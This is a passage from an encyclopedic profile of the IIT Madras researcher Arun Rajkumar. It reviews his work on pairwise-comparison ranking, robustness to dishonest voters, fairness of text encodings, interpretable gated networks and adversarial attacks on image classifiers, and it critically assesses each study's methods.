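PairwiseBlockRank's leads on tennis and the small sushi set are no larger than the variation between runs. The tested version could switch to Copeland's ranking when that fitted the data better, which may explain some of the ties. PairwiseBlockRank did much better on artificial data from the local-global model, where its error soon approached the minimum while the other methods stopped improving.

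Rajkumar and his co-authors presented two further models at workshops in 2023. In the distinguishing feature model of Parhi and Rajkumar (2023), the result of a comparison depends on the feature that best tells the two items apart. With three numbers per item, the model can represent cycles of any length, though not every pattern of preferences. Parhi and Rajkumar fit the model with a neural network from which a user can read each item's numbers.

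Mir and Rajkumar (2023), in *Learning from Pairwise Comparisons Under Preference Reversals*, model an effect that psychologists have long studied. A shopper may prefer a cheap camera to a better one, then switch to the better one after seeing a third that costs even more but is no improvement on it. Most models of pairwise comparisons do not account for the other options on display.

### Voters who lie

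All of these models assume that voters answer honestly, if inconsistently. On a public website, some voters may be spammers or competitors of the firm whose products they are judging. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) divide voters into honest ones, who follow BTL, and "Byzantine" ones, who may vote however they like. The Byzantine voters can work together, and they know the true scores, the ranking algorithm, which pairs are being compared and how every honest voter has voted.

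Arnhav Datar was an undergraduate at IIT Madras. Rajkumar and John Augustine supervised the project, which won him the prize for the best B.Tech project in 2022. Another of Rajkumar's students, Athul M. A., had won the prize for the best M.Tech project the year before. They wrote a short paper together on how influence spreads through groups.

Rank Centrality fails against a simple attack. Suppose 30% of voters always choose the weaker item. An item that should win 75% of its comparisons with another then wins only 52.5%, and one that should win 60% wins only 42%, so it appears to be the worse of the two. Collecting more votes only makes these wrong figures more precise. In simulations with 200 items, this attack made Rank Centrality's ranking almost random when about 30% of voters were dishonest. Datar and colleagues proved that for some sets of scores, a fixed share of dishonest voters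 causes an error that never goes away.

A single vote can't expose a liar, because honest voters sometimes choose the weaker item too. Asking the same question again doesn't help either, since the model assumes that each voter would repeat the same answer. The new algorithm therefore asks each selected voter to compare one item with a whole set of opponents, and looks for suspicious patterns:

1. It gives each opponent a plus or a minus sign and adds up each voter's answers with those signs.
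2. It finds the median total. As long as most voters are honest, this is close to what an honest voter would be expected to score.
3. It marks the voters whose totals are far from the median, and removes them if there are too many to be a coincidence.
4. It repeats this for every possible choice of signs, and then for every item.
5. It runs Rank Centrality on the remaining votes.

Checking every choice of signs matters because liars could make their overall totals look normal by favoring an item against half its opponents and voting against it in its other comparisons. Some liars may still get past the filter, but only if they are few or vote much as honest people do, and in either case they can do little damage.

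An item with 20 opponents has more than a million possible combinations of signs. A faster version splits the opponents into small groups and checks each group separately, so two groups of ten need only 2,048 checks. The faster version's running time grows with the square of the number of items.

The theory is far from practical use. With the thresholds from the proof, the fast version would remove no voters unless there were more than $10^{21}$ items, so with fewer items it would behave exactly like Rank Centrality. Datar and colleagues used looser thresholds in their experiments, and the fast version's error was about half that of Rank Centrality against the most damaging of the four simulated attacks. The filter also needs many answers from each voter about the same item, and most public data sets don't record who cast each vote.

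Their guarantee requires a majority of voters to be honest, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid this requirement. Suppose half the voters vote honestly according to the true scores, and the other half vote as honest voters would if a different set of scores were true. If the two halves swapped roles, the votes would look the same, but the correct answer would be different. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases, so none can be right more than half the time in both.

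### PARWiS and later use by others

Rajkumar and Dev Yashpal Sheth designed PARWiS for cases where only the winner matters and comparisons are scarce. They presented it at the data mining conference ICDM in 2021. The Wadhwani School of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence's *Pairwise Comparisons* page gives two or three comparisons per item as a typical limit. For fifty essays, that is 100 to 150 comparisons. PARWiS estimates BTL scores with a spectral method, then chooses the next pair based on how much its result could disrupt the current ranking. Other researchers reimplemented it in *PARWiS* (2026) and added a version that uses contextual information.

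BTL has also become the usual assumption when developers train language models from human comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that maximum likelihood can recover the scores under BTL if the scores depend linearly on known features, but that training on those estimates can still fail. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines what such training learns when BTL is false. Rajkumar and Agarwal studied a similar question for rankings in 2014, but these results about language models are other researchers' work.

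His work on cycles has a more direct connection to language models. Developers often use one model to judge the answers of others, and these judgements can form cycles. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) builds on the result in his 2021 and 2022 papers that an exact best ranking is quick to find when two numbers represent each item. It compares its method with his, which tries every starting point and counts every contradicted majority equally, whether it is 51% or 99%. The new method instead finds the most likely ranking, which gives more weight to larger majorities. It adds an arrow that cancels the sum of the items' arrows, and the position of this extra arrow shows where on the circle to start the ranking.

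In random examples, the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities was not the most likely one in 15% of cases with four items and 64% of cases with 32. Liu and colleagues also tested their method on 3,600 small sets of judgements by language models, with each set comparing seven systems. The two-number model accounted for 89% of the variation in the log odds. In the sets that contained a cycle, the method's rankings fell short of the best possible score by 44% less than Borda's did.

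## Fairness, interpretability and the responsible AI centres

At IIT Madras, Rajkumar has also worked on whether the decisions organisations make about people using machine learning are fair to different groups, and whether anyone can explain them. He belongs to the institute's two research centres that deal with such questions.

### The two centres

The Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (RBCDSAI) dates from August 2017 and covers data science in general. IIT Madras' *Deployable Artificial Intelligence* names Rajkumar as principal investigator of the centre's work on "deployable AI", which includes fairness, explanation, privacy and handling data that changes over time.

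Some of the project's plans are specific to India. One is to find out whether an admissions system could follow the principles of social justice in the Indian constitution. The researchers would write these principles as rules or logical statements, then design classifiers that check their decisions against the rules and adjust. Another is to ask doctors, nurses and patients at hospitals in Chennai what they know about AI. Rajkumar's one paper on fairness, described below, addresses a much narrower question.

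He was program chair of the centre's first two conferences on deployable AI, both held online. The first, on 16–18 June 2021, was about explainable AI (RBCDSAI's *First Conference on Deployable AI* (2021)). The second, on 7–10 March 2022, added sessions on AI that works with human assistance and AI that runs on small devices. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence co-organised the second conference.

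The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) opened in April 2023 with funding from Google. Its head is Balaraman Ravindran, who also heads RBCDSAI. CeRAI lists Rajkumar among its people, and two of its projects name him:

- CeRAI's *Ethical and Explainable AI in Fintech applications* starts from the lack of any agreed definition of fairness and looks for mathematical ones that suit financial services. In 2021 Jain wrote that his group was working with AmEx labs on unbiased methods for assessing credit risk, which may be the same project.
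- CeRAI's *Paradigms, Interpretable Models, Algorithms for AI-based Human in the Loop Learning*, with Harish Guruprasad Ramaswamy and Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan, is about students who drop out of NPTEL courses. The aim is to predict who will leave, offer help such as a link to an earlier video, and give an understandable reason for each intervention.

CeRAI also publishes policy proposals, including a framework for "frugal AI" that Deccan Chronicle covered in *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026). Rajkumar's membership is not evidence that he agrees with these proposals.

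### Measuring bias in encoded text

A computer has to encode a document as a list of numbers before a classifier can work with it. In *Closing the Gap in the Trade-off between Fair Representations and Accuracy*, Rout, Sai and Rajkumar (2024) asked whether this encoding preserves the texts of different groups equally well. They presented the paper at a workshop on deployable AI at AAAI 2024.

They used 1,192 Hindi documents from bail cases in Uttar Pradesh, half with Hindu applicants and half with Muslim ones. The publishers of the data had removed most names, so the researchers inferred religion from those that remained. They also used two sets of 4,000 English tweets, one balanced by gender and the other by ethnicity. The tasks were to predict whether the court granted bail and whether a tweet was hate speech.

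Each word starts as a list of 50 numbers, called its embedding. Two simple ways to combine the embeddings of a text are the vector average, which takes the mean in each position, and vector extrema, which takes the value farthest from zero in each position. If a text has three words with the two-number embeddings (0.2, −0.9), (0.5, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2), the average is (0.2, −0.2) and the extrema are (0.5, −0.9).

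To compare groups, Rout and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of encodings varies most. Keeping only the first $k$ directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ gives an approximate reconstruction of each encoding $s$:

$$\hat{s} = \mu + \sum_{m=1}^{k} \left(u_m^\top (s-\mu)\right) u_m,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the encodings. The reconstruction error is the difference between $\hat{s}$ and $s$. If it is larger for one group, the main directions capture less of what varies in that group's texts. Rout and colleagues count an encoding as fair if the groups' errors are equal for every $k$.

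The table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine with each encoding. For comparison, it shows the score from giving every text in the full data set the more common label.

| Data | Extrema | Average | Same label for every text | Encoding with the smaller gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, by religion | 65.97% | 74.35% | 58.14% | Average |
| Tweets, by gender | 63.00% | 79.63% | 63.92% | Extrema |
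| Tweets, by ethnicity | 62.00% | 84.38% | 61.35% | Extrema |

Rout and colleagues see a trade-off in which the fairer encoding is usually less accurate, but on the bail data the average is both fairer and more accurate. On the tweets, extrema has almost no gap between groups, but its classifier is about as accurate as one that calls every tweet harmless, so little is lost by giving it up.

Their proposed compromise is a weighted mixture of the two:

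$$s = \lambda \, s_{\text{average}} + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{extrema}}.$$

They recommend $\lambda = 0.97$ for both sets of tweets, which they say narrows the gap while maintaining accuracy. For bail, the best weight depends on the number of directions kept. The source of 0.97 is unclear, since they tried weights in steps of 0.1, but they may have read it off a curve drawn between 0.9 and 1. They also compared the weights by accuracy on the test data, which tends to make the chosen weight look better than it would on new texts.

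The gap between genders is unlikely to be chance, because with the average encoding it was about ten times the gap between random halves of the same gender. The lengths of the encodings could account for part of it. Rout and colleagues doubted that length explained much, because the two groups' mean lengths, 4.86 and 4.70, differ by less than the typical variation within a group. That comparison is too lenient, because with 2,000 tweets in each group the difference is about 11 times its standard error. The group with the longer encodings also has the larger reconstruction error.

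More seriously, equal reconstruction error does not show that decisions are fair. Suppose 100 Hindu and 100 Muslim applicants should all get bail, and a classifier grants it to 90 of the Hindu applicants and 60 of the Muslim applicants. PCA could still reconstruct both groups' documents equally well, even if the encodings made an applicant's religion obvious, which would make discrimination easier.

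Courts had granted bail in 45% of the Hindu cases and 39% of the Muslim ones. Differences between the cases may explain this gap, but a classifier trained on these outcomes could reproduce it even if the encoding preserved both groups' documents equally well. The direct check is to compare error rates by group, such as how often each group is wrongly refused bail. Rout and colleagues mention earlier research that does this, but they report only overall accuracy and leave the effect of their measure on the classifier's decisions to future work.

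The bail results are also uncertain because the test set had only 192 documents. The difference between 74.35% and 65.97% is about 16 documents, and each figure has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points.

The word embeddings, GloVe for English and FastText for Hindi, were already old by 2024. They give a word the same numbers in every sentence, so "bank" has one embedding whether it means a lender or the side of a river. More recent fairness research often uses language models, in which a word's encoding depends on the words around it. Rout and colleagues cite a 2022 example on toxic text, and CeRAI's *Safe AI* lists work on whether large language models are ready for use in Indian law. Researchers can calculate reconstruction error for these models' encodings too, but the results for GloVe and FastText may not hold for them.

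### Making a neural network easier to interpret

Rajkumar's work on interpretability is with Lakshminarayanan, and concerns a type of neural network in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total only if it is positive. Each unit therefore acts as a gate that is either open or shut. A signal can take many paths from the input to the output, and a path contributes only if all its gates are open:

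$$\text{output} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \text{input} \times \text{product of gates} \times \text{product of weights}.$$

In 2020, Lakshminarayanan and Amit Vikram Singh separated these roles by using one network to set the gates and another to supply the weights. In *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* (2022), Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar tested how much information the second network needs. They replaced every pixel of its input with the number 1 and shuffled the order in which the gates were applied to its layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one such network still classified 93.5% of images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary version.

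This is surprising if one thinks of a network as building up a picture layer by layer, from edges to shapes to objects. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that the gates are the place to look for an explanation. To make the gates easier to interpret, they removed the non-linear steps from the network that sets them. In the resulting deep linearly gated network, each gate opens or shuts according to a single weighted sum of the pixels.

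The best version scored 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The ordinary network scored 93.6% and 73.4%. But the best version keeps one non-linear step, max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch. Without max-pooling, the scores fell to 87.0% and 61.5%.

They argue that the network is interpretable because each gate is simple, but they did not test whether people could use the gates to understand or predict its answers. Even a small network with four layers of 128 gates has about 268 million routes through its gates, so a person can inspect individual gates but not all their combinations.

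### How attacks change the gates

The 2022 preprint suggested using the new design to study adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) did this with two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

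Their attack takes 40 steps. Each step nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the network's error, with a limit of 0.3 on the total change to any pixel. The defence, adversarial training, trains the network to classify attacked images correctly. Rao and colleagues compared networks trained this way with networks trained normally.

| Network and data | Normal training: clean images | Normal training: attacked images | Adversarial training: clean images | Adversarial training: attacked images |
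|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.7% | 1.6% | 66.4% | 49.8% |
| Fully connected, Fashion MNIST | 88.6% | 3.7% | 62.6% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 98.4% | 0.05% | 97.5% | 78.9% |

Each gate in these networks opens for images on one side of a flat boundary and shuts for images on the other. The attack can change the network's answer only by flipping gates. Rao and colleagues found that adversarial training puts many boundaries farther from the images, so fewer gates flip. When they disabled the gates with the most distant boundaries, the adversarially trained networks lost much of their accuracy, which suggests these gates are important to the defence.

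Distance is only a rough guide to how easily a gate flips, because the attack can change every pixel at once. Suppose two gates have boundaries at distance 1 from an image. Changing each pixel by 0.3 cannot flip a gate that depends on a single pixel, but it can flip one that depends equally on all 784, because together the changes can move the image by up to 8.4.

Attacks also made images of different digits open more of the same gates. In the convolutional network with normal training, the overlap between the gates opened by 0s and by 1s rose from 59.7% to 78.1% under attack. With adversarial training, it rose only from 66.2% to 70.2%. Rao and colleagues then generated images to match the typical gate pattern for each digit. When the patterns came from attacked images, the images generated from the adversarially trained network still resembled the digits, while those from the normally trained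 network were mostly noise.

The fully connected results are harder to interpret because adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy on clean images, so some of the differences in the gates may come from the network being a worse classifier. The convolutional network on MNIST avoids most of this problem, since its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Rao and colleagues tested only one kind of adversarial training and left larger designs, such as the transformers used in today's language models, to future work. They hope their findings will lead to better defences but do not propose one.

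### Public statements and teaching on AI safety

Rajkumar has said little in public about AI's effects on society. Jain, who profiled him in September 2021, reports that he believes ethical, legal, privacy and explainability problems need attention before AI is used at full scale. She also says he is concerned that digital technology has not reached everyone in India. On 26 September 2023 he gave a webinar on fairness, which TalentSprint's *Application of Data Science and AI in the Real-world* (2023) summarises without quoting him.

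In 2024 he was one of three instructors for an NPTEL course, *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar, 2024). Of the 11,880 people who enrolled, 5,114 (43%) registered for the examination, a much higher share than for his machine learning course in Tamil that year. The syllabus covered privacy, fairness and regulation, as well as "rogue AGI" and the argument that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power. The syllabus does not show which instructor taught which topic, and Rajkumar does not appear to have publicly stated his views on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation.
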